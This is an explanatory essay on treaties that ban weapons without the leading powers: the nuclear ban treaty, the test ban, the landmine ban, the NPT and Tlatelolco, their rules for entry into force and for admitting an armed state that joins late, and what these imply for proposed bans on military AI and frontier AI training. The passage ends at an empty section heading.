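# Treaties that ban weapons without the leading powers, and whether the same design could restrict military AI and frontier AI training

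## What a prohibition treaty is, and who stays outside

A prohibition treaty is an agreement under which every member state gives up a weapon or an activity entirely. Governments have written such treaties against biological weapons, chemical weapons, anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and, in 2017, nuclear weapons. Nearly every state has joined the bans on biological and chemical weapons. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the bans on landmines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons. The nuclear ban, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), has 75 members, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) has joined.

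Two proposals would apply the same kind of ban to artificial intelligence, one to its military uses and the other to training the most capable models. A handful of states hold most of the capability in AI too, and any of them might refuse to join.

### Whom a treaty binds

No world legislature can impose disarmament on an unwilling state. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders, but the five states with a veto there all have nuclear weapons. Everyone else has to rely on consent, under rules set out in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent, and Article 35 requires consent to an obligation to be express and in writing. A state is a party if it has consented to the treaty and the treaty is in force for it. Every other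 state is a non-party, whether it never signed, signed without ratifying, or withdrew. Parties must carry out the treaty in good faith and cannot use their own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

States usually consent to an arms treaty in stages. Negotiators first adopt a text. At a conference, this normally takes two-thirds of the states present and voting, and a vote in favour does not commit a state to anything. A state may then sign. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that signing at this stage expresses a willingness to continue the process but does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms. The signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not become a party. A government that signed the nuclear ban and then started building a bomb would breach that duty,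 but one that only delayed the next step for ten years would not.

After signing, a state can ratify the treaty, which means accepting it as binding. The time between the two steps lets the government win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. It then deposits a document with the treaty's depositary, or official keeper, who for the TPNW is the UN Secretary-General. A state that never signed can instead accede, a single act with the same legal effect as ratification.

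The last stage is entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding. For the TPNW, this came ninety days after the fiftieth ratification or accession. Honduras deposited the fiftieth on 24 October 2020, and the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021. For a state that joins later, the ninety days run from the date of its own deposit. The status list in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) shows how differently states have moved through these stages. Thailand signed and ratified on 20 September 2017, the day the treaty opened for signature. Ghana signed the same day and ratified eight years later. Brazil also signed that day but had not ratified as of March 2026. Mongolia acceded in 2021 without having signed.

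A treaty's rule can bind states that have not consented to it only if it becomes customary international law, meaning a general practice that states follow because they regard it as law. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention leaves room for this. A ban that nearly every state observes can become custom, but this is much harder for a ban that the main possessors of the weapon reject, because their practice, and that of the allies who rely on them, is evidence against the custom.

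### A ban for all, two classes, or a ceiling

The older and far larger nuclear agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), sorts its members into two classes instead of banning the weapons for everyone. Article IX, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1969), defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that met that test are the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five commit themselves under Article VI to pursue disarmament. Because the date is fixed, India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by disarming. It has never joined, and neither have Pakistan and Israel. North Korea joined and later announced that it was leaving.

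The NPT has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The great advantage of its two-class design is that it includes the five nuclear-weapon states. The drawback is that Article VI, on disarmament, sets no deadline, and the states that gave up the option of a bomb have been waiting more than half a century for the five to disarm. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference failed to agree on an outcome for the third time running. The immediate dispute was over Iran's nuclear programme, but the drafts had already lost much of their disarmament language, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters afterwards that the armed states were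 wrong to assume others would keep their half of the bargain regardless.

Rivals can also leave the weapon legal and agree on how many each may have. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Neither government had to consider nuclear weapons illegitimate to sign it. Each accepted a ceiling because the other did, so such a treaty lasts only as long as both want it. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and at the end of November the president of the UN General Assembly noted that strategic arsenals had no binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

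These designs have very different consequences for a leading power, meaning a state with a large share of the capability in question. A numerical limit cannot exist without the leading powers, and a two-class treaty attracts them by recognising the position they already hold. Under a ban for all, they would have to give up more than under the other designs and would get no special status, so they have the least reason to join. But states without the weapon can write such a ban and bring it into force on their own, as they did with the TPNW.

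### The nuclear ban treaty

The campaign for the TPNW grew out of frustration with the NPT. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. When the NPT's 2015 review conference collapsed, the states behind these conferences turned to the UN General Assembly. No nuclear-armed state could block talks there, because the Assembly acts by majority vote, whereas the NPT's review conferences seek consensus. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)* records that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the 2016 working group, which recommended negotiations by 68 votes to 22 with 13 abstentions, and that every vote against came from a US ally.

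They also boycotted the negotiations. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands, a NATO member, voting against and Singapore abstaining.

Under Article 1, a party may "never under any circumstances" develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, transfer or receive them, or use or threaten to use them. Non-nuclear members of the NPT had already accepted much of this. The most important additions concern states that have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's. A party may not assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty forbids, or allow another state to station nuclear weapons on its territory. A NATO government therefore could not join and continue to host American bombs or take part in planning their use. Article 16 prohibits reservations, so an ally cannot join while exempting itself from particular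 clauses. Parties must also help victims of nuclear use and testing and clean up contaminated land. Article 4 allows a state with nuclear weapons either to disarm and then join, or to join and then disarm to a timetable.

The nuclear-armed states object that the treaty distracts from other disarmament work and could weaken the NPT by letting governments choose which set of obligations to accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* (2025). In October 2020, days before the fiftieth ratification, the United States urged members to withdraw, saying the treaty "turns back the clock on verification and disarmament". The worry about choosing between treaties looks overstated. Joining the TPNW releases nobody from the NPT, and Article 3 requires a non-nuclear party to keep its existing inspection agreements with the International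 Atomic Energy Agency, or to conclude a comprehensive one if it has none. The complaint about verification is stronger, because the treaty creates no inspectorate of its own. Supporters answer that the treaty expressly outlaws nuclear weapons, which the NPT never did, and helps to strip them of legitimacy. The Arms Control Association, which is sympathetic to the treaty, concedes that it "by itself will not eliminate any nuclear weapons".

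In 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty. Nine years later, it has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it. Headlines often combine these figures into "more than a hundred countries". Four of the 101 (the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue) are not members of the United Nations, which leaves 97 of its 193 members, the smallest possible majority. The parties include Mexico, Indonesia, South Africa, Austria, Ireland and Kazakhstan. The states outside include the nine nuclear-armed states and those under American nuclear protection. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the protected states as the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan. Dozens of countries with neither nuclear weapons nor American protection have not signed either. Switzerland, Argentina and Egypt, for example, were missing from the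 status list of March 2026.

The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, and all nine armed states stayed away. Forty-six states came as observers. Japan and the NATO members declined to observe, as Jiji Press reported in *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, the parties rejected nuclear deterrence as a mistaken concept that endangers everyone and called on all non-parties to join. They also agreed on a UN-run scheme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off the trust fund that would pay for this help over the long term.

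The conference could agree easily partly because nobody in the room had weapons to dismantle. Its organisers nonetheless see an effect on the absent states. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*, Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed to a British inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and a French law widening compensation for test victims, both from the days around the conference. The timing suggests a link, but Parke campaigns for the treaty, and other pressures could explain both moves. Neither move reduces an arsenal, and the UN expects the world's total of more than 12,000 warheads to rise.

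### Two bans that exist only as proposals

A narrow ban on military AI would cover only autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone that a soldier launches over an area is autonomous in this sense if its software picks out a vehicle and dives at it, but not if the soldier steers it by video link and chooses the vehicle. The definition also covers some old and fairly uncontroversial machines, such as the ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react, so a drafter must either exempt these or explain to navies why they should give them up. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. A wider ban would reach software that never fires anything, such as programs that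 propose targets to officers, or AI in the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry launch orders, where the TPNW's parties have just called for human control. It would restrict ways of using software, much of which also has civilian uses, rather than objects that one can count.

A ban on frontier training would apply earlier, to the making of the model. Frontier training means training an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Supporters of a ban mostly want to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at practically all cognitive tasks. They would stop the training runs that might lead to ASI and leave smaller models alone. That requires a size threshold, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10^15 of them a second. A hundred thousand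 such chips, running for ninety days at 40 per cent of their top speed, perform about 3 × 10^26.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which triggers extra duties but no prohibition. Thresholds appeal to drafters because a developer can calculate the computation from the chips and the time before a training run starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. But computation is only a proxy for capability. As methods improve, developers can train equally capable models with less computation, so a threshold that covers only the most dangerous models one year may miss equally dangerous ones a few years later.

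The leading powers in frontier AI are the United States and China, and a training ban that both refused would leave out most of the relevant chips, companies and engineers. Under the law of treaties, a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. Any influence the ban had on such a state would have to come from limits on what its allies and suppliers may do, from a change in what its own public will accept, or from terms that make it easier to join later.

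## Who must agree before a ban takes effect

A government that opposes a weapons ban can always stay out of it, but whether it can also stop other governments from banning the weapon among themselves depends on two choices by the treaty's sponsors. The first is the forum, since some negotiating bodies decide by consensus, which lets a single state block a text, and others vote. The second is the entry-into-force clause, which sets how many states must ratify before the treaty takes effect and sometimes specifies which ones.

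In 1996, a consensus rule blocked two bans in Geneva, one on landmines in the spring and one on nuclear tests in August. Supporters got around the rule both times. The landmine ban took effect in 1999, but the test ban is still not in force because each of the 44 states named in its text must ratify it first.

### Taking landmines out of the consensus forum

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or near them, often years after the fighting has ended. The broadcaster RFE/RL (1997) reported that they killed or injured some 26,000 people a year, most of them civilians. Governments first took up the problem in the CCW, the consensus forum where autonomous weapons were on the agenda in November 2026. Maslen and Herby (1998) recall in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the CCW's first review conference closed on 3 May 1996 with tighter rules on mines but no ban, to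 widespread dismay. Both belonged to the Red Cross delegation at the conference that later wrote the treaty banning the mines.

Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to a meeting in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and fifty took part. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, called on them to adopt a treaty within a year, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *International Strategy Conference*. The governments had no mandate from the CCW or the United Nations and did not need one, since any group of states may write a treaty for itself.

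The United States preferred the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that also decides by consensus. In early 1997 it was trying to add a landmine ban to the Conference's agenda by 27 June, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Some developing countries objected that rich countries wanted to take away the poor man's weapon. Others supported a ban but thought a humanitarian matter did not belong in an arms control body. The Conference never began negotiations. On 27 June the Canadian-led group finished a meeting in Brussels that 154 states attended, and 97 of them signed a declaration supporting the ban, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*.

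The final negotiation opened in Oslo in September, under rules that required two-thirds of the delegations to approve any change to the draft. In the CCW, one state could keep a ban out of the text, but in Oslo a state that wanted an exception had to persuade two-thirds of a conference that had met to adopt a ban. The Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* reported that summer that many of the sponsors would have preferred the United States to stay away rather than come to rewrite the draft. The United States came anyway and asked for an exemption for the Korean Peninsula, where its forces relied on mines. It later dropped that request and proposed to defer some provisions for nine years. The other delegations rejected its later proposals as well, the Arms Control Association reported, and the United States withdrew. Axworthy said that the pro-ban states "were not prepared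 to pay any price" for American participation.

About a hundred countries adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September 1997 at a conference that Russia, China and India did not attend. In December, 122 states signed it. The treaty needed only forty ratifications to take effect, and these could come from any states. It reached that number by September 1998 and entered into force on 1 March 1999.

Other campaigns copied the method. Human Rights Watch (2011) credits the Ottawa talks as the model for the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which a group of willing states wrote in 2007 and 2008. When the CCW tried to agree on weaker cluster munition rules in 2011, supporters of the new convention rejected them and the talks collapsed, so a consensus rule can also block weaker rules that would compete with a strong ban. The TPNW's sponsors took a less radical course through the UN General Assembly,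 which gave them a UN mandate and let them proceed by vote. The Conference on Disarmament remains deadlocked. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies records that in 2024 Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, long-standing supporters of a treaty to end production of nuclear explosive material, indicated that other forums could be considered for it.

### The test ban and its 44 states

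The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those underground. The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating it in January 1994. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history by a campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, shows that delegations gave little thought to the entry-into-force clause until the last months. In earlier treaties, negotiators had settled that clause easily at the end.

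Japan would have let the treaty take effect after 30 ratifications and Australia after 60. Sweden proposed 40, as long as these included the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. Britain, Russia and China also wanted to require India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear capabilities and had stayed out of the NPT. Michael Weston, the British ambassador, argued that a number alone would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join. Pakistan and several Arab states agreed, because each wanted a particular neighbour to be required to join.

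India had called for a test ban since 1954, but it now believed the treaty would freeze the five powers' lead. It asked them to commit to eliminating their weapons within ten years, and they refused. In June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would accept no language affecting its sovereign right to decide whether to join. A month later she said that countries that insisted on listing India did not want the treaty to enter into force.

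Naming the eight states was awkward for almost everyone. Japan and South Africa feared that it would confer a status on the three outside the NPT, and Israel wanted to stay ambiguous about whether it had the bomb. So the drafters looked for a neutral criterion that would include all eight. They first tried the 37 states that were to host key stations in the treaty's monitoring network, but India then withdrew its stations. The final text lists the 44 states that were taking part in the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996 and were listed by the International Atomic Energy Agency as having a power or research reactor. This gave Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo the same veto as the United States. Frontline, an Indian magazine, attributed the clause to backroom manoeuvres aimed at India, Pakistan and Israel.

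On 20 June the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, had proposed a compromise. If the listed states had not all ratified after five years, 75 ratifications from any states would bring the treaty into force. Any ratifying state could instead demand a conference, which could go ahead by a two-thirds vote. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected this. Johnson judges that China, Russia and Britain would not have abandoned the treaty over a looser clause. Her evidence on Russia is second-hand, from a former American official who remembered a memo from Moscow proposing a treaty among the five. Her evidence on Britain is firmer, because at the end of June London told Weston to be more flexible, after Bill Clinton had raised the matter with John Major. By then Ramaker was closing the text.

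On 8 August India proposed a clause requiring ratification by any 65 states, which would have let the treaty take effect without India. The other states did not take it up, and India vetoed the treaty text. It then stopped the Conference from sending the General Assembly even a procedural report that omitted the treaty. Belgium's ambassador used a gap in the rules to get around this. During a speech of thanks on the last day, he asked for the draft to be issued as an official document at his government's request, and the president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Australia took that document to New York, where the General Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three, with India, Bhutan and Libya against.

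Moving the treaty from Geneva to New York overcame India's veto on the text, but the text kept its list of 44 states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. India objected that this clause had no precedent and ran contrary to customary international law, according to *History of the Treaty*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The legal objection is weak because the clause obliges no listed state to ratify, as Ramaker stated on the record. In practice, the clause harmed the other states, which could not bring their own treaty into force.

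As of September 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) and 179 had ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications were missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Nine were also missing at the end of 2008. Indonesia's later ratification reduced the number to eight, and Russia's revocation brought it back to nine.

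Several of the nine are waiting for one another. Pakistan said in 1996 that it would sign when its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean when India did. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, Egypt argues that calls for the treaty's entry into force are not viable until every state has joined the NPT. Egypt is most concerned about Israel, which has not joined. Vladimir Putin justified withdrawing Russia's ratification by pointing out that the United States had never ratified the treaty, which the US Senate voted down in 1999.

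The treaty has no procedure for breaking this deadlock. Its Article XIV lets the ratifying states hold conferences on speeding up ratification, but the conferences decide by consensus and cannot waive the ratification requirement, as FAS's *Article XIV* explains. They have taken place every two years or so since 1999. The fourteenth, in 2025, called entry into force uncertain, according to the CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network.

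Nuclear testing has nonetheless almost stopped. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945 but fewer than twelve in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, since the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped before it existed. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed, carried out all the known tests since it opened for signature. The restraint also looks less secure since October 2025, when Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, though it remains unclear whether it will.

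### Requiring a number or requiring names

| Treaty | How states adopted the text | Ratifications required | From opening for signature to entry into force | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | General Assembly vote | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 others | 1 year 8 months | 191 parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Consensus in the Conference on Disarmament | Any 65 | 4 years 3 months | 193 parties (2025) |
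| Mine Ban Treaty | Stand-alone conference with a two-thirds rule | Any 40 | 1 year 3 months | About 160 parties |
| TPNW | UN conference, by vote | Any 50 | 3 years 4 months | 75 parties |
| CTBT | General Assembly vote, after a veto in the Conference on Disarmament | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | 179 ratifications |

If a treaty can take effect only after named leading powers join, each of them has a veto. Requiring only a certain number of states lets the others proceed, but the resulting treaty may bind nobody who has the weapon. Weston's case for naming states rests on reciprocity. A government may hesitate to give up an option for good while its rival keeps it, and a ban without the rival may not be worth much. George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia's nuclear politics, disagreed in a memo to the negotiators in June 1996. He wrote that if India was unlikely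 to sign, making the treaty depend on its signature was self-defeating, and that turning the question into a public test of Indian sovereignty would make signature even less likely. Events supported his argument, as the strict clause brought in neither India nor Pakistan and has kept Britain, France and 177 other willing states from having a treaty in force.

Requiring few ratifications can put pressure on a hesitant power. The Chemical Weapons Convention reached its sixty-fifth ratification on 31 October 1996, before the United States or Russia, which held by far the largest stocks, had ratified. The treaty would therefore take effect 180 days later with or without them. The Clinton administration warned the Senate that the United States would lose posts and influence in the new organisation if it ratified late. The United States ratified in the last days of April 1997, and Russia followed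 in November. The NPT also gained members after it took effect, including China and France in 1992.

The entry-into-force rule does not explain why major powers joined the chemical weapons ban and the NPT. The Mine Ban Treaty and the TPNW have rules at least as easy to satisfy, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. The United States and Russia had helped write the chemical weapons ban and had signed it, and the NPT offered China and France recognition as nuclear-weapon states. A deadline persuaded governments that already wanted most of what the treaty contained. The nuclear-armed states reject the aim of the TPNW, so they lost nothing they valued when it took effect without them.

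### The Tlatelolco waiver

Latin American governments combined strict conditions with an early start in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which makes Latin America and the Caribbean a zone free of nuclear weapons. On paper, the conditions were as strict as the CTBT's. Every state in the region had to ratify the treaty. Outside powers had to ratify two protocols, one for countries with territories in the region and one in which the nuclear-weapon states promise to respect the zone. Members also had to conclude safeguards agreements, which let the International Atomic Energy Agency account for and inspect their nuclear material. Cuba was the last state in the region to ratify, in 2002, so without an exception the treaty would not have taken effect for 35 years.

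However, any state could waive these conditions for itself, in whole or in part, by attaching a declaration to its ratification. The treaty then immediately bound that state in its relations with others that had done the same. Eleven states had waived the conditions by 1969, enough to set up the treaty's own agency. States with a rival could hold back. Brazil ratified in 1968 without the waiver and so was not bound, and Argentina signed but did not ratify. Both ran nuclear programmes with facilities outside international inspection. In 1994, after they had settled their nuclear rivalry, Argentina ratified with a waiver in January and Brazil issued one in May. Johnson reports that diplomats credited the waiver with preventing any one government's domestic politics from delaying the other states. However, no state in the region had nuclear weapons, so the waiver has never been needed to persuade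 a nuclear-armed state to disarm.

Australia proposed the same device for the CTBT, and Mexico had recommended it earlier. Other delegations objected that Tlatelolco's inspections ran through separate agreements between each state and an existing agency, while the test ban needed a shared worldwide network that somebody would have to build and pay for. Austria suggested letting the ratifying states decide together, after two years, to apply the treaty provisionally. The United States answered that a provisional treaty would lack the legal force to impose an inspection on a suspected violator.

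The worry about the monitoring network proved mistaken. The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996 and have built about 90 per cent of the stations without the treaty in force. The work currently costs about $140 million a year. The stations detected all six North Korean tests. The American objection has proved sounder, because until all 44 required states ratify, no member can demand an on-site inspection to establish whether a suspicious tremor was a bomb.

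## How a state that has the weapon can join

No nuclear-armed state helped to write the TPNW, but its negotiators included rules that would let one join later. Article 1 forbids parties to possess nuclear weapons, so without these rules a state that joined while still armed would immediately break the treaty. Under Article 4, a state can disarm and then join, or join and then dismantle its weapons on a timetable that the other parties approve. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons* calls these routes destroy-and-join and join-and-destroy. The Monitor is a yearly survey by Norwegian People's Aid, which supports the treaty. No state has used either route.

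### Disarming first

Destroy-and-join applies to any state that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day the conference adopted the treaty, and eliminated its whole programme before the treaty took effect for it. The state must also have dismantled its weapons factories and laboratories or irreversibly converted them to other uses. The date stops a state from dismantling its weapons in private after 2017 and then joining as if it had never had any. South Africa destroyed its bombs decades earlier, so it joined under the ordinary rules.

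After joining, the state must cooperate with a "competent international authority", which the treaty does not name. The authority verifies that the state has permanently eliminated its weapons programme and reports to the other parties. Within 180 days the state must also start negotiating a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agreement must be in force within 18 months. The agreement must allow inspectors to give credible assurance that the state is not diverting declared nuclear material from peaceful uses and has no undeclared material or activities anywhere. Parties that never had the bomb have lighter obligations under Article 3.

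If a state destroys its weapons before joining, the other parties never have a nuclear-armed member. The weakness is that the authority arrives only after the weapons are gone, so it has to work out how many there were.

### Joining first

Under join-and-destroy, the state is at first exempt from Article 1(a), which bans developing, making and possessing nuclear weapons. Since the state must destroy its weapons, the exemption can sensibly cover only keeping the existing stock until it is destroyed. The other prohibitions apply in full from the first day. The state may not use or threaten to use its weapons, hand them to anyone or help another state with a nuclear programme. Nuclear deterrence depends on at least an implied threat of use, so the state would have to give up deterrence when it joined, years before it destroyed its last warhead.

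The state must also remove its weapons from operational status immediately. The treaty does not define "operational status", but removal would presumably mean at least taking warheads off missiles and storing bombs away from aircraft.

Within 60 days the state must submit a plan for eliminating its programme, including the facilities. The plan must be legally binding and set dates, and others must be able to verify that the state has carried it out. The state negotiates the plan with the competent international authority, which puts it to the next meeting of the parties or review conference for approval. The treaty has no rule for what happens if the meeting rejects the plan. Until it has carried out the plan, the state must report its progress to every meeting and review conference.

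The negotiators left the destruction deadline to the first meeting of the parties, held in Vienna in June 2022. The parties set a maximum of ten years, according to the decisions reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. They allowed an extension of up to five years, but only to overcome unexpected difficulties and for no longer than strictly necessary. A state requesting an extension must explain what went wrong and submit a new destruction plan that addresses it.

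Ten years looks short at the recent pace of dismantlement. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor estimates that the United States dismantled 184 warheads in 2022 and Russia about 100. At that pace, the United States would need eight years and Russia fourteen to dismantle only the warheads they had already retired. But neither government was in a hurry. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to 12,512 at the start of 2023, an average of more than 1,500 a year. At that rate, the nuclear-armed states could dismantle the rest in about eight years, so the Monitor's view that even the largest arsenals could be eliminated within ten seems plausible. The facilities could take longer. Read literally, the ten-year limit applies to destroying the weapons, and the plan sets the dates for the facilities.

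A join-and-destroy state can wait until it has carried out the plan to start negotiating its safeguards agreement, which may take another 18 months to enter into force. Article 4 therefore does not require the state, while it destroys its weapons, to accept the agency inspections that a destroy-and-join state must accept soon after joining. The authority would have to cover that gap through the plan, which could require inspections from the start. Once the safeguards agreement is in force, the state makes a final declaration to the UN Secretary-General that it has met its obligations.

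Under Article 9, the disarming state "should" also bear the costs of destruction and verification. The article uses the stronger "shall" for the cost of meetings, so the wording leaves room for other states to help pay. A poor state with a large arsenal would probably ask them to.

### Weapons that belong to an ally

Some states host another state's nuclear weapons. Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Turkey have long hosted American bombs, and Belarus says it hosts Russian weapons. If one of these states joined, it would have to ensure that the weapons left promptly, and in 2022 the parties set a maximum of 90 days. This limit is much shorter than ten years because the owner only has to take the weapons home.

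In the meantime, Article 4 exempts the host from the bans on stationing and transferring nuclear weapons. It suspends the transfer ban because returning the bombs to their owner could otherwise count as a transfer. The competent international authority has no role. The host declares to the Secretary-General that the weapons have gone, and the ordinary safeguards rules of Article 3 apply to the host.

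A NATO member would probably find it easier to meet the 90-day limit than to give up nuclear planning with its allies, which it would have to do on the day the treaty took effect for it. Such cooperation has been growing. In their 2023 declaration, the parties noted that more states had nuclear guarantees and stationing arrangements than at their previous meeting.

### A joining state's calendar

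Suppose an invented state, Lorvania, has 200 warheads and decides to join first and disarm afterwards. The parties will next meet in New York from 27 November to 1 December 2028, according to the Japanese newspaper Akahata (*核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに*, 2026). Lorvania wants them to approve its disarmament plan there, so it deposits its accession on 1 March.

| Date | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | Lorvania deposits its accession with the UN Secretary-General | Article 14 |
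| 30 May 2028 | The treaty takes effect for Lorvania, which must immediately take its weapons off operational status. If no authority exists, the Secretary-General must call an extraordinary meeting | Articles 15 and 4 |
| 29 June 2028 | Last day to declare that it has nuclear weapons | Article 2 |
| 29 July 2028 | Last day to submit its elimination plan | Article 4(2) |
| 27 November to 1 December 2028 | The parties can approve the plan if Lorvania and the authority have agreed on it | Article 4(2) |
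| Late 2036 | Last regular meeting at which Lorvania can ask for more time, if meetings continue every two years | Article 8 and the 2022 decision |
| 30 May 2038 | Last day to destroy the warheads, counting ten years from entry into force | 2022 decision |
| 30 November 2039 | Safeguards agreement must be in force if Lorvania completed its plan and opened talks on 30 May 2038 | Article 4(3) |
| 30 May 2043 | Latest possible end of destruction, with a full five-year extension | 2022 decision |

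Some of these dates depend on interpretation, because the 2022 decision does not specify when the ten years begin. If they ran from approval of the plan, Lorvania would have until 1 December 2038.

The tightest stretch is in 2028, when Lorvania and the authority would have 121 days between the last day for submitting the plan and the opening of the meeting to agree on how to dismantle an entire nuclear weapons programme. The authority might not have a staff yet if the extraordinary meeting had only just designated it. If the two sides did not agree in time for the November meeting, the plan would probably wait until 2030, unless a third of the parties backed a request for another extraordinary meeting. Lorvania's weapons would be off operational status, but there would be no approved schedule for destroying them. A sensible government would settle most of the plan with the parties before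 depositing its accession, which the treaty does not prevent.

If Lorvania instead dismantled everything first and deposited its accession on the same day, it would have to begin safeguards talks by 26 November 2028. The safeguards agreement would have to be in force by 30 November 2029, ten years earlier than under join-and-destroy.

### The authority that would check

Article 4 requires the parties to designate one or more authorities to negotiate and verify disarmament, but it sets no date. In the 2022 Vienna Action Plan, the parties took the view that they did not have to designate one at their first meeting, or even before the treaty took effect for a state with weapons. The treaty supports this view, since it provides for an extraordinary meeting if no authority has been designated by the time it takes effect for such a state. The parties argued that the work was substantial and needed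 further reflection and scientific advice. In the meantime, they set up an informal working group led by Mexico and New Zealand.

The group has moved slowly. *TPNW Informal Working Group*, a page by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, lists one meeting in November 2022 and four in 2023, although Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor had expected about one a month in 2023. The co-chairs reported to the parties' second meeting at the end of that year, which renewed the group's mandate and replaced Mexico with Malaysia as co-chair. In March 2025 the third meeting extended the working groups until the review conference. In September 2026 the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki wrote in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* that the parties were still discussing which body would verify a future member's disarmament, and with which techniques.

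At the review conference, members again stressed the need to advance a verification mechanism, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Afterwards Kawasaki listed verification among the areas of progress. However, the parties probably deferred designating an authority again. The Los Angeles Times and Jiji's *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕* both covered the new scheme for victims and the plans for a trust fund, but neither mentioned an authority, which would have been the treaty's first institution for disarmament. The parties' next regular opportunity to designate one is the 2028 meeting, which Indonesia will chair.

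Some nuclear-armed states, their allies and NATO call disarmament under the treaty "unverifiable", and the missing authority seems to support them. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor replies that the TPNW is the only binding multilateral treaty that requires verification of nuclear disarmament, which the NPT does not. It expects the parties to take many years to agree on a general method, then choose an authority, and then adapt the method to whichever state joins. It also cites a 2022 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, edited by the physicist Pavel Podvig, whose contributors expect a state that has decided to disarm and join to be eager to prove it, so inspections would be less adversarial than those between Cold War rivals.

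This is a reasonable defence of not building an inspectorate in 2022 for a member that may not come for decades, but it is less convincing as a reason for not naming anyone. The treaty allows several authorities, so the parties could make the International Atomic Energy Agency responsible for nuclear material and choose an authority for warheads later. The agency's governing board would have to agree, and the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT normally sit on that board. A possessor that was seriously considering membership would want to know who would inspect its most secret sites, and the parties cannot yet tell it.

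### How older treaties admit latecomers

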